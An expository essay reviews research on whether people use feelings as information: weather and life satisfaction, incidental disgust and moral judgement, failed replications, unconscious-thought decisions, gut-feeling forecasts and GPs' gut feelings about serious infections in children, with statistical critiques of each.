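Few people can review their whole life when a phone interviewer asks how satisfied they are with it. According to Schwarz and Clore's feelings-as-information account, they instead ask themselves, usually without noticing, "How do I feel about this?" and treat their current feeling as the answer. Because the feeling doesn't show where it came from, they can mistake gloom caused by rain for dissatisfaction with life.

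Two older accounts explained such effects by association. In the first, people come to like whatever is present when they feel good, whether or not it caused the feeling. Clore had worked on this theory, but wondered why, if it were true, people didn't fall in love with whoever paid their wages. In the second, a bad mood brings bad memories to mind, and people judge their lives by those memories.

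The accounts differ over what should happen when someone points out the true source of the feeling. On the feelings-as-information account, people subtract whatever they put down to other causes:

feeling about my life = current feeling − part due to other causes

Suppose a student's mood on a rainy day is −2, where 0 is neutral. If she doesn't think about the rain, she subtracts nothing and takes −2 as her feeling about her life. If the interviewer asks about the weather, she may attribute the whole −2 to the rain. That leaves −2 − (−2) = 0, so she must judge her life by other things, such as her friends and her grades. The account also predicts that if she believes something around her should be lifting her mood by one point and she still feels −2, she should conclude that her feeling about her life is −2 − 1 = −3.

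On the association accounts, she should remain less satisfied whatever the interviewer asks, because the question about the weather doesn't cheer her up or remove the bad memories.

Schwarz and Clore's other experiment addresses a possible objection from defenders of the memory account, that people also discount memories if they think the rain brought them to mind. Sixty-one students went into a small, dark, soundproof room and wrote in detail about a happy or sad event in their lives. The researchers told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects.

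Students who wrote about a sad event were less satisfied with their lives, but the effect was much smaller if they could blame their mood on the room. It was larger if they thought the room should have cheered them up, as expected if people subtract the room's supposed influence from their mood. All of these students had just spent a long time recalling something sad, and the story about the room gave them a reason to distrust their mood but not their memories.

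The subtraction should work for good moods too, but in both experiments, pointing out a source of the mood changed only the ratings of people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore first suggested that most people usually feel mildly good, so only a bad mood needs explaining. If so, looking for an explanation should distract sad people from other tasks. But in later experiments, sad people weighed the arguments in a persuasive message more carefully than happy people did. Schwarz now thinks that a bad mood signals a problem and so prompts careful thought. This might also explain the difference between good and bad moods, if sad people are more likely to work out what a remark about the weather implies, but neither of the original experiments tested it.

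Work by Leonard Martin and colleagues gives another reason to prefer the informational account to simple association. If people who feel happy after a sad story are asked how well it made them sad, they conclude that it failed. Their happiness lowers this rating because the question is about sadness. If happiness worked by simple association, it should have raised every rating of the story.

### Weather and life satisfaction in large surveys

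The weather effect was very large. Simonsohn puts the standard deviation of the students' ratings at about 1.69, so ratings on sunny and rainy days differed by a full standard deviation. He compares this with the difference of about 1.5 points, on the same scale, in life satisfaction between people who have married in the past year and people who have been widowed.

It was also imprecise. If Schwarz and Clore divided the 84 students evenly among the six combinations of weather and opening remark, the main comparison involved only 28 people. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.4 to 3.0 points.

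Large surveys have found far smaller effects. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) matched about a million Americans' answers to the weather on the day of the interview and found essentially no relation between weather and life satisfaction. John Feddersen and colleagues analysed about 90,000 observations from an Australian survey and detected a weather effect, which they compared to that of acquiring a mild disability. Simonsohn describes the effect in that survey as basically zero. Both descriptions can be right if a mild disability also changes people's ratings very little.

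Simonsohn considers three ways to reconcile these surveys with the original study. The first is that Schwarz and Clore chose unusual days, whereas the surveys covered the whole year. But the difference in 1983 came from the rainy days, which were much like the days before them. Lucas and Lawless also looked separately at unseasonable days and at days when the weather differed from that of the days before, and found no larger effects.

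Survey respondents may also have already attributed their mood to something else, since they answer many questions before the one about life satisfaction. Simonsohn replies that the Illinois students had also been judging things all day before the phone rang. The Australian ratings varied slightly less than the students' did, so the greater diversity of a national sample probably didn't hide an effect. The survey also followed the same people over time, which removes much of the remaining noise.

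A more recent survey did find an effect. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of nearly 30,000 people in China, who were interviewed up to five times between 2010 and 2018. People were slightly more satisfied with their lives on sunnier days. Sunshine after the interview did not predict their answers, so the seasons or local climate probably don't explain the result. But the effect was stronger in people who worked outdoors. Sunshine can make a farmer's day better, so a higher rating need not come from a misplaced feeling.

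The surveys test the weather effect better than they test the theory. Schwarz made this point to Simonsohn, noting that the surveys did not measure mood. Weather can influence a judgement through mood only if it changes mood, and Simonsohn cites evidence that it does so very little. Suppose rain lowers mood by a tenth of a standard deviation, and half of any change in mood carries over to life satisfaction. Life satisfaction would then fall by a twentieth of a standard deviation, less than a tenth of a point on the 1983 scale, even though mood had a considerable effect on it. Simonsohn accepts that the theory could be right even if current weather has no effect on reported life satisfaction.

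Experiments that directly change mood avoid this problem. Stevie Yap, Lucas and colleagues (2017) ran nine, with larger samples than the original studies. Some closely followed those studies, and others tested the same idea in a new way. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than the earlier ones. This is stronger evidence against the theory than the weather surveys are, at least for judgements about life as a whole.

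### Disgust and moral judgement

Researchers have tested the same idea with moral judgements, using disgust as the misplaced feeling. Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that disgust suits these tests better than anger. People usually get angry because they think someone has done wrong, so anger already includes a moral judgement, but a bad smell can disgust people without anyone doing wrong.

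Landy and Goodwin distinguish three claims. The weakest is that wrongdoing disgusts people, and the evidence for this is fair though imperfect. A stronger claim is that disgust from another source makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. The strongest is that such disgust can make a harmless act seem wrong.

In 2011, Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet drink or water, then asked how wrong it was for the characters in six short stories to do things such as shoplift, take bribes or eat a dead pet dog. People who had the bitter drink judged the characters more harshly, by 1.09 standard deviations compared with water and 1.22 compared with the sweet drink.

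In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies. They used the original stories and checked that people found the bitter drink disgusting. When they combined the studies, the effects were smaller than the original ones, and all the confidence intervals included zero. When they analysed all the ratings together, people judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after water, but no more harshly than after the sweet drink. If disgust were responsible, the bitter drink should have differed from both.

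A related idea, that feeling clean makes people more lenient, did no better. In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues found that people judged less severely if they washed their hands after something disgusted them. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* reports a replication with the original materials and enough people for a better than 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the originals. The replication found no evidence that cleanliness made people more lenient.

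Landy and Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments that had induced disgust before or during moral judgements. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and it was largest when tastes or smells induced the disgust. After they corrected for signs of publication bias, the average was −0.01. They regard 0.11 as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had changed something besides disgust.

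| Comparison | Original effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction on sunny and rainy days | about 1.0 standard deviation (84 people in the whole study) | close to zero in the American and Australian surveys |
| Moral judgement after a bitter drink or water | 1.09 (54 people after exclusions) | smaller, with an interval that includes zero (1,137 people) |
| Moral judgement after a bitter or a sweet drink | 1.22 (same people) | smaller, with an interval that includes zero (same people) |
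| Moral judgement with or without induced disgust, all methods | – | 0.11 before correction for publication bias, −0.01 after (50 experiments) |

Small samples help explain why the early effects were so large. Eskine and colleagues compared 15 people who had the bitter drink with 21 who had water. With groups this small, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.11 standard deviations, any significant result would overestimate it at least sixfold.

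But the replications don't prove the effect is zero. A researcher would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11. Ghelfi and colleagues had around 380 for each drink, so they could rule out effects like the original ones but could easily have missed one of 0.11.

### Smaller effects, causes and bias

These results weaken the causal claim where it should have been easy to support. If people treat whatever they feel as a response to what they are judging, then changing their mood should change their judgement, but in the larger studies it has very little effect.

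One explanation is that feelings contribute little to judgements of this kind. People usually have settled views about shoplifting and know a good deal about their own lives, so a passing feeling may not add much. Feelings could still matter more when people have little else to go on, as with word triads they can't solve. Another explanation is that people are good at telling incidental feelings from integral ones, which are about the thing being judged. Integral feelings could then have a large effect even though incidental ones have almost none. But this would undermine the assumption that people use a feeling unless something makes them question its source, which is what makes feelings-as-information so easy to test. We can't tell from the replications which explanation is right, because they did not vary integral affect.

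Landy and Goodwin conclude that their results count against strong claims about the causal role of affect in moral judgement. The results do seem to count against the claim that any passing disgust makes people judge more harshly. It is less clear that they count against a role for disgust at the act being judged, because none of the 50 experiments set out to manipulate it.

The surveys suggest that weather causes only a tiny error in reports of well-being. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, however, argue that such reports don't reflect a stable inner state, because people form them on the spot and the context has pronounced effects. If the weather really changed ratings by 1.7 points, a government comparing the well-being of two regions might mostly be comparing their rainfall. Individual moods would largely cancel out in an average over many people, but the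 effect of weather would not, because it affects everyone in a region at once.

*A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, on the blog Replication Index, calls the evidence for their claims weak and biased. It also distinguishes showing that people can use an induced mood from showing that they do so in ordinary surveys. A 2025 review, *How weather conditions affect well-being*, still presents the sunny-day result as established fact.

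Suppose we pick at random one person who has just had a bitter drink and one who has had water. With an effect of 1.09, the first would make the harsher moral judgement about 78% of the time. With an effect of 0.11, the figure is 53%, close to the 50% expected with no effect, so a nasty taste would make little difference to how harshly someone judges.

### When people go by their feelings

Average effects may be small partly because people use their feelings only in some conditions. On the feelings-as-information account, a feeling should affect a judgement only when it seems relevant. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) describes research showing that people who expect their mood to distort a judgement sometimes overcorrect. In the subtraction above, a student who feels −2 but blames −3 on the rain would end up at +1, and rate her life higher because of her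 bad mood. If some people overcorrect and others don't correct at all, the average effect can be close to zero even though mood affected both groups.

However, people don't always stop relying on a mood when they know its source. Västfjäll and colleagues cite a study by Karen Gasper and Clore in which chronically anxious people kept relying on their mood after the researchers had made its source obvious. So did people who normally paid little attention to their feelings, perhaps because pointing out the source drew their attention to a mood they would otherwise have ignored.

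People should mistake the source of a mood more easily than the source of an emotion, because an angry person usually knows what the anger is about. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may influence unrelated judgements most after it has faded into general irritability. But the appraisals that come with an emotion may be more persistent than its unpleasantness. Västfjäll and colleagues note that appraisals may still have effects when people know where the emotion came from, which could be why incidental fear and anger can affect estimates of risk.

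Motivation matters too, as research on the ease of remembering shows. In a 1991 study by Schwarz and colleagues, people who had to recall many examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled only a few. The first group took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive. When they could blame the difficulty on a distraction, the result reversed. In later studies, people tended to go by ease when they had little reason to think hard, and by what they remembered when the judgement mattered to them.

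Mood may also affect how much people trust their other feelings. *In the winning mood* (de Vries, Holland and Witteman, 2008) tested this with the Iowa card game. The researchers expected happy players to act more readily on their early gut feelings about the decks, and so to do better, but only soon after the first big losses.

In the first study, 53 students rated their mood and then played. Happier students chose more cards from the good decks between cards 21 and 40 (r = .35), but mood made no clear difference at any other stage. In the second study, 52 students first watched a funny clip from *The Muppet Show* or a sad one from *Schindler's List*. Between cards 21 and 40, those who saw the funny clip took about 13 of their 20 cards from the good decks, compared with about 11 for those who saw the sad one. A third study, with 32 students and a computer version of the game, found a similar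 difference at that stage, but the sad players did better in the last 20 cards.

The results fit better with the idea that mood changes how people use their feelings about the decks than with the idea that a good mood makes people like whatever they are looking at. That would have made happy players like all four decks more, which would not have helped them choose. But de Vries and colleagues did not measure players' feelings about the decks, and many players already know something about the decks by card 40. Happy players may therefore have learned faster, or sad ones may still have been thinking about the film. The two experiments also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether a good mood helped or a bad one hurt. All three studies together had only 137 players, more than the original weather and bitter-drink studies but far fewer than the replications that failed to confirm them.

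## Choosing and forecasting by feeling or by reasons

In the mood experiments, researchers changed people's feelings and measured the effect on their judgements. Other researchers instead changed how people chose, for instance by telling them to follow their feelings or to think of reasons, and then checked how good the choices were.

Researchers need a standard to judge whether feelings or reasons lead to better choices and forecasts. Some ask people later whether they are satisfied with their choice, some write a problem that has a best answer, and some check forecasts against a real event, such as an election. The case for feelings looks quite different depending on the standard.

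### Reasons for liking a poster

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study of 243 students, analysing reasons also made their course choices match expert opinion less well. However, someone who enjoys a jam that experts dislike hasn't clearly made a mistake.

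Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore let people judge their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Twenty-two of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The other 21 answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and, while the experimenter was out of the room, picked one to take home.

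Of the women who had written about their studies, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had given reasons. About 25 days later, on average, an experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. The women who had given reasons were about 0.7 standard deviations less satisfied. With only 40 women reached, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.4.

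Wilson and colleagues think people find it easy to say why they like a joke but hard to say why they like a Monet. The women listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92), but for the art posters the two numbers were closer (1.59 and 1.20). Their ratings followed their reasons very closely. When they chose their posters, they liked them as much as the other women liked theirs. Wilson and colleagues think that once the women were home, they forgot their reasons and their usual taste returned.

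If this is right, only women whose choice had changed should have been disappointed. But women who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than the other women who took one (−.10 against .23 on a standardised scale). These groups had only 14 and 19 members, so the gap may be due to chance. Or giving reasons may lower satisfaction regardless of which poster a person takes.

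The study also doesn't quite compare feelings with reasons, because nobody told the women who wrote about their studies to follow their feelings, or measured those feelings. It shows that explaining a preference can do harm, but it doesn't show that affect helps. The harm seemed larger in women who had taken few art courses, although the difference from the others was not statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues don't expect it when people choose a can opener, since people can easily say what makes one good.

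### Whether satisfaction is a fair test

People's satisfaction with a choice depends partly on how they made it. Kirkebøen and Nordbye (2017), in *Intuitive Choices Lead to Intensified Positive Emotions*, asked 90 students in Oslo to imagine decisions such as picking a lodger, where a gut feeling favoured one candidate and the references favoured another. If the choice turned out well, students expected to be more satisfied after following the gut feeling (8.11 on a nine-point scale, against 7.39 after following the facts, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations). If it turned out badly, they expected only slightly more regret after following the gut feeling, and that difference was not statistically significant.

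Imagined satisfaction may differ from real satisfaction, so Kirkebøen and Nordbye also asked 88 students and 99 experienced engineers about conflicts between intuition and analysis in their own lives. Both groups tended to report stronger emotions after intuitive choices, especially good ones. However, people choose which experiences to report, and they may have favoured successful hunches because these make better stories than successful analyses.

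Experiments with evenly matched options avoid this problem. Medical News Today describes four by Sam Maglio and Taly Reich, in which more than 450 people chose between equally appealing flats, mugs, DVD players or restaurants, either by gut feeling or by weighing pros and cons. According to the University of Toronto's *Decision-making*, people who went with their gut felt more conviction about their choices because they saw those choices as a truer reflection of themselves. Better choices can't easily explain the extra conviction, since the options were equally appealing.

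*Choice protection for feeling-focused decisions* (2020) reports seven further studies in which people who had chosen by feeling defended their choice more firmly against attempts to undermine it, in both their actions and their thoughts. So a researcher can't avoid the problem by checking whether a poster is still on the wall, because a person may keep it up out of loyalty to the choice.

This might explain why the women in Virginia who had given reasons were less pleased even with a Monet. The explanation would fit better if the other women had consciously followed their feelings, but we don't know that they did.

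Another possible standard is whether a choice agrees with what the person preferred earlier. In *This outcome feels right!* (2021), people rated options in one session, and in a later one a coin flip suggested one of them. They felt better about the suggestion when it was the option they had rated as more attractive, so the feeling was a valid sign of their preference. But their final choices matched their earlier ratings no more closely than those of people who had no coin, so the extra feeling apparently didn't improve their choices.

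### Problems with a best option built in

An experimenter who writes the options can make one better than the rest, usually by giving it more good features, and can then score choices without considering anyone's satisfaction.

Mikels, Maglio and colleagues (2011), in *Should I go with my gut?*, used this approach in four experiments. They told some people to focus on their feelings about the options and others to focus on the details, and varied how complex the choice was. When the choice was complex, people who focused on their feelings made better decisions, both by the objective score and by their own assessment. People who had focused on their feelings chose worse if they then had time to deliberate. This fits the poster study, in which thinking about reasons led people away from a preference that had served them well.

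Comparing two instructions can't show whether feelings help or details interfere, but an earlier experiment also included people with no instruction. Mikels, Löckenhoff and colleagues (2010), in *Following your heart or your head*, found that younger adults did better when they focused on information than when they had no instruction. Older adults did worse when they focused on information than when they focused on emotion or had no instruction, so the instruction to focus on information lowered their performance.

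*Emotional and Deliberative Processes in Decision Making*, a summary by Mikels's laboratory at DePaul University, reconciles the results for younger adults by saying that they benefit from relying on their feelings when a decision is exceptionally complex. One plausible reading is that people of any age decide better from a rough overall impression when there are more details than they can hold in mind. But the laboratory has found cases in which relying on emotion and intuition led older adults to make worse decisions.

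Counting good features can fail to credit a sensible choice. Suppose one flat has nine good features out of 12 and another has six, but the first is next to a nightclub. A light sleeper who takes the second gets no credit. Random assignment puts similar numbers of light sleepers in each group, but the instruction might change how much weight they give to noise.

### How a feeling could add things up

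If an overall impression can guide judgement better than a list of details, it must contain information from those details. *I Like It But I Don't Know Why* (Betsch, Plessner and colleagues, 2001) proposes that each time people meet something pleasant or unpleasant, they respond with some intensity, and their minds add the response to a running total for that thing, called a value account. The total is easier to retrieve than memories of individual occasions, so people use it when they have little time or attention. Three experiments in the article supported the theory.

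Betsch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2003), in *Intuition beyond recognition*, tested intuitive judgement using stock market returns. People watched advertisements on a screen while taking in the daily returns of several shares. Because their attention was split, they had no useful memories of the individual returns and had to evaluate the shares intuitively. The share that appeared least often had the highest total return, and the one that appeared most often had the lowest. People preferred the share with the highest total even though they were slower to recognise it.

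This is an exception to the mere exposure effect and to the idea that people like whatever they process easily, both of which imply that people would prefer the share they had seen most. But the design can't show that people add returns up rather than average them, because a share with the highest total and the fewest appearances must also have the highest average.

To separate the effect of totals from that of averages, the longer series must have the higher total and the lower average. In a made-up example, a share with ten returns of 10 has a total of 100, while a share with four returns of 20 has a total of only 80 but twice the average. *Why we should quit while we're ahead* (2019) reports four such experiments, in which rapid sequences of numbers represented a basketball player's performances, a lecturer's feedback or a slot machine's rewards. People told to use their intuition followed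 the averages more than the totals, but this depended on whether they saw and judged the sequences one by one or in groups.

The difference affects how good the intuition is. In one task, people rated players' eligibility for the Hall of Fame. If intuition averages, a player with a few brilliant seasons will be rated higher than one who had the same seasons followed by several merely good ones, which is hard to defend as a judgement of a whole career.

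The shares experiment shows that people can form a sensible preference from information they can't recall. It is weaker evidence that the preference is a feeling, because the researchers inferred the feeling from the evaluation, as Zajonc did with his polygons. The mind could keep a running score without any pleasure or displeasure.

### Unconscious thought

In articles from 2004 and 2006, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues made the bolder claim that people make better complex decisions if they stop thinking about them for a while and do something else. According to them, unconscious thought, which has far more capacity than conscious thought, works on the problem in the meantime. News reports turned this into advice for the public.

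This claim differs from the idea that people should follow their feelings. A person could think unconsciously without any affect, or consult a feeling without taking a break. People often group the two because both seem to favour the gut over deliberation.

In the standard experiment, people read a long list of facts about several cars or flats, one fact at a time. Some then think about the options for a few minutes while others do a puzzle, and everyone picks one. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted people chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated.

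Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, repeated the experiment with 399 students in Amsterdam. They used the conditions that a 2011 meta-analysis by the theory's supporters had found most favourable. Students saw 48 facts about four options, each fact for 2.5 seconds. The best option had nine good features out of 12, two others had six and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes on a word-search puzzle.

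Participants chose the best option 61.9% of the time after the word search and 58.2% after deliberating, a difference that was not statistically significant. The margin of error on that difference is roughly seven percentage points either way, so the word search may still give a small advantage, but not one close to the earlier gap of 31 points.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 7.83 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size supporters would expect. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of such an effect at about one in nine.

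The results from the Amsterdam students also didn't support the idea that earlier experiments had handicapped the deliberators by making them think for too long. Half of the students could stop when they were ready, and took only 23 seconds on average. They chose no better than the students who had to wait three minutes.

Small samples seem to explain more of the apparent advantage of unconscious thought. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker (2008) had already failed to find the advantage in 98 Australian students and saw little evidence for it across 17 experiments, in which the largest effects came from the experiments with the fewest participants. Each person usually makes only one choice in this task, so chance strongly affects the results of small groups.

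Nieuwenstein and colleagues combined 61 effects, including their own. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four favoured deliberation and 45 favoured neither. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but correcting for publication bias reduced it to 0.02 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). The correction adds hypothetical results to make the distribution of effects symmetrical, and it can be wrong if small studies differ from large ones for some other reason. The Amsterdam experiment, which doesn't depend on this correction, also suggests that distraction has little or no advantage.

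Some researchers have proposed that doctors too might diagnose better after a distraction. According to *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015), published attempts to show this have had inconsistent results.

### Predicting elections, films and the weather

Forecasts can be checked against real events, which neither the forecaster nor the experimenter controls. In *Feeling the Future*, Pham, Lee and Stephen (2012) report eight studies in which people who trusted their feelings made more accurate forecasts than people who did not. They call this the emotional oracle effect.

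In six of the studies, the researchers changed how much people trusted their feelings by asking some to describe two occasions on which trusting their feelings had been right, and others to describe ten. Having to find ten makes people trust their feelings less, for the same reason that recalling many assertive acts made people rate themselves as less assertive. People then made their forecasts in what was presented as a separate study. In the *American Idol* study and one of the weather studies, the researchers instead asked people how much they usually trusted or relied on their feelings when making predictions.

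| Forecast | People in study | High trust | Low trust | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic presidential nominee, 2008 | 229 | 71.9% correct | 63.9% | .24 |
| Box-office order of three new films | 171 | 47.5% | 24.4% | .57 |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 | 104 | 40.9% | 24.2% | .30 |
| Dow Jones share index a week later | 135 | wrong by 480 points | wrong by 655 points | .36 |
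| College football final (knowledgeable half only) | 306 | 56.9% | 46.8% | .30 |
| Local weather in two days, July 2009 | 52 | 47.1% | 27.8% | .60 |
| Local weather in two days, trust measured | 116 | 35.5% | 17.1% | .28 |
| Local weather in two days, March 2011 | 175 | 53.9% | 21.4% | .48 |

In three studies, a third group described Google searches instead of occasions when they had trusted their feelings. Across these studies, 53.2% of forecasts were correct in the high-trust groups, 31.9% in the low-trust groups and 34.4% in the Google groups. This suggests that trusting feelings improved accuracy more than distrusting them reduced it. People in the high-trust groups weren't noticeably quicker or more confident.

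Pham and colleagues considered two explanations. People who trust their feelings might be in tune with the public, which would help them forecast the success of films and the results of elections but not the weather. Or feelings might be what they call a "privileged window" onto things a person has learned without noticing, such as what the sky in their town looks like before rain. The weather studies and some limits on the effect support the second explanation. Trusting feelings did not help people forecast college football if they knew little about it, and it did not clearly help with forecasts of the local weather two weeks ahead or of the weather in Beijing or Melbourne.

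The effect itself is open to doubt. The election, film and sports studies each asked everyone about the same event or group of films. Likewise, the singing contest study had 104 participants but only one outcome to predict. That outcome, Kris Allen's victory, was a surprise. If people who trust their feelings are more willing to back an outsider, they will seem to predict better whenever an outsider wins. Even they were right only 40.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

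The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Pham and colleagues report a p value just under .07 for the election and under .02 for the first weather study, but ordinary comparisons of the two groups give about .19 and .18. The published values match a calculation that treats the low-trust group's success rate as exactly known, although in the first weather study it came from only 18 people. The evidence from the film study and the last weather study is stronger, but most of the main p values in the article lie between .01 and .07. This pattern can be a sign that researchers selectively reported the analyses that worked, and a large preregistered replication would be a natural way to check.

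Pham and colleagues also point out that the share of high-trust people who picked Barack Obama for the nomination was close to his price on prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes. But the two numbers measure different things. A price of 70 cents on the dollar means traders gave Obama about a 70% chance, and if everyone in the study had agreed with them, 100% would have picked him.

The share index study also lacks an obvious comparison, with a forecast that simply repeats the previous day's closing level. Students knew that level, and repeating it may have given a smaller error than 480 points. If so, the students who trusted their feelings may just have forecast closer to that level.

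### Predicting what other people will like

Forecasting a film's takings is an unusual kind of judgement, because the thing to be predicted is itself made of people's reactions. A forecaster's own liking is then a small sample of the outcome. Suppose that

one person's liking = appeal shared by the public + personal taste

and that the shared appeal accounts for a quarter of the variance in liking from film to film. One person's liking will then correlate at √.25 = .50 with the average liking of a large crowd. For the average of 30 people, personal taste largely cancels out, and the correlation becomes √(.25 / (.25 + .75/30)), or about .95. None of the 30 has to know anything about films. They do have to resemble the crowd, because a taste they all share with each other but not with the public won't cancel out.

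Averaging 30 visitors' feelings about a flat would give a good forecast of how the next visitors will feel about it, but all 30 could be wrong about whether it is damp. Feelings don't provide a shortcut for forecasting rain either.

In *Mass-Scale Emotionality Reveals Human Behaviour and Marketplace Success*, Matthew Rocklage, Derek Rucker and Loran Nordgren (2021) measured how much emotion the wording of online reviews conveyed. "Lovable" and "flawless" are both very favourable, but "lovable" expresses more feeling. Among nearly 2,400 films, those with more emotional reviews tended to earn more later, and the same measure predicted book sales and restaurant reservations. Star ratings were an unreliable predictor, partly because about half of the reviews on Amazon and Yelp give the top mark.

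This separates how strongly reviewers feel from how favourably they judge, which few of the studies of choice do. It doesn't show that feelings cause the sales, because a heavily advertised film might attract both a large audience and devoted fans who write emotional reviews.

In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson looked for affect in brain scans of 30 people deciding whether to fund real projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds when people expect a reward, predicted each person's own decisions. But only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would raise their money on the website weeks later; the 30 people's decisions did not. They found the same pattern in a second study.

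In terms of the equation above, the early response to a project may contain more of what people have in common, while the final decision adds more personal factors, such as how much money someone has to spare. *Neuroforecasting Reveals Generalizable Components of Choice* (Genevsky, Knutson and Lester Tong, 2025) supports this. Forecasts from people's choices depended on how well the sample represented the market, but forecasts from activity in the nucleus accumbens did not. Calling this activity a feeling is still an inference, since the region also responds in ways that people may not notice or report.

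Success in these studies means money raised or copies sold. A project can excite thousands of backers and never deliver anything. Researchers would have to follow the funded projects to find out whether the same brain responses predict which ones deliver what was promised.

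## Gut feelings of doctors and investors

Doctors and investors have gut feelings in the course of their work, without a researcher telling them to trust one. If they record the feeling at the time, researchers can later check it against the outcome. If researchers ask about past decisions instead, people may remember the hunches that came true and forget the rest.

### Serious infections in children

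Most children who see a general practitioner (GP) with a cough or a fever get better by themselves, but a few have pneumonia or another serious infection that is easy to miss early on. *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) followed 3,890 children aged up to 16 who had been ill for five days or less and saw GPs or community paediatricians in Flanders. Of these, 21 went into hospital for at least a day with a serious infection, most often pneumonia.

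At the end of each consultation, before any test results came back, the doctor recorded a clinical impression and a gut feeling. The clinical impression was whether the child's history, appearance and examination pointed to a serious illness. The gut feeling was whether the doctor felt that something was wrong, even without knowing why, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a yes. Because the doctors recorded the two separately, the researchers could check whether the gut feeling added any information about the 3,369 children whom doctors had judged not seriously ill.

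| Doctor's gut feeling | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Something is wrong | 2 | 44 |
| Nothing wrong | 4 | 3,319 |

Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill children for whom the doctor had the feeling, here 2 of 6, or 33%. Specificity is the share of the other children for whom the doctor did not have it, here 3,319 of 3,363, or 98.7%. The likelihood ratio compares how common the feeling was in the two groups:

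likelihood ratio = (2/6) / (44/3,363) = 25.5

Among all 3,890 children, including those who looked seriously ill, sensitivity was 61.9%, specificity 97.2% and the likelihood ratio 22.4.

To see what a hunch says about a particular child, we multiply the odds of serious infection by the likelihood ratio. A child whom the doctor had judged not seriously ill had a 0.2% chance of a serious infection, which is odds of about 0.002. Multiplying by 25 gives odds of 0.05, or a chance of about 5%. (The exact counts give 2 in 46, or 4.3%.)

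So about 95% of these alarms were false, yet a child who prompted one was over 20 times as likely to be seriously ill as the average child in the group. Both are true because serious infection is so rare. For a gut feeling to be right even half the time, its likelihood ratio would have to be about 500. The absence of a gut feeling was much less informative. It lowered the chance of serious infection only from about 0.18% to 0.12%, because doctors had no gut feeling about four of the six children who were seriously ill.

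Van den Bruel and colleagues think a gut feeling about a child should prompt a full examination, advice from a more experienced doctor, and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't recommend sending every such child to hospital. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work to catch two serious infections among 46 children.

The ratio of 25.5 depends on two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. If doctors had not had a gut feeling about one of them, the ratio would have been about 13. The gut feelings may also have helped produce the outcomes they predicted, because doctors referred children more often when they had one, and hospitals then did more tests. The researchers reply that the ratio was similar in children whom doctors had judged not seriously ill and so had not referred at first. This is somewhat reassuring, but that ratio depends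 on the same two children.

### Where the doctors' feeling came from

Among children who did not seem seriously ill, one of the strongest predictors of a doctor's gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds by about 36. Convulsions may have had an even larger effect, but the estimate was very imprecise. Doctors were also more likely to have a gut feeling if the child did not laugh, had lost weight, breathed fast or was less conscious than normal. Temperature made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected a high fever without an obvious cause to alarm doctors.

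The effect of parents' concern needs some caution. The researchers had told doctors that a gut feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother, so some doctors may have reported one simply because a parent was worried. But the worry itself was informative, since parents' sense that an illness was different had a likelihood ratio of 14.4 for serious infection, according to *Patients’ gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals’ decision making*. Much of the accuracy of doctors' hunches may therefore have come from taking parents seriously.

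Together, the recorded cues explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could reflect unrecorded cues, differences between doctors, or chance.

A larger study in England gave a less favourable result. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed more than 8,000 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Doctors and nurses had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases, compared with 3% in Flanders. They prescribed antibiotics and referred children to hospital more often in those cases. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling did not predict whether a child would go into hospital or come back with a worsening illness.

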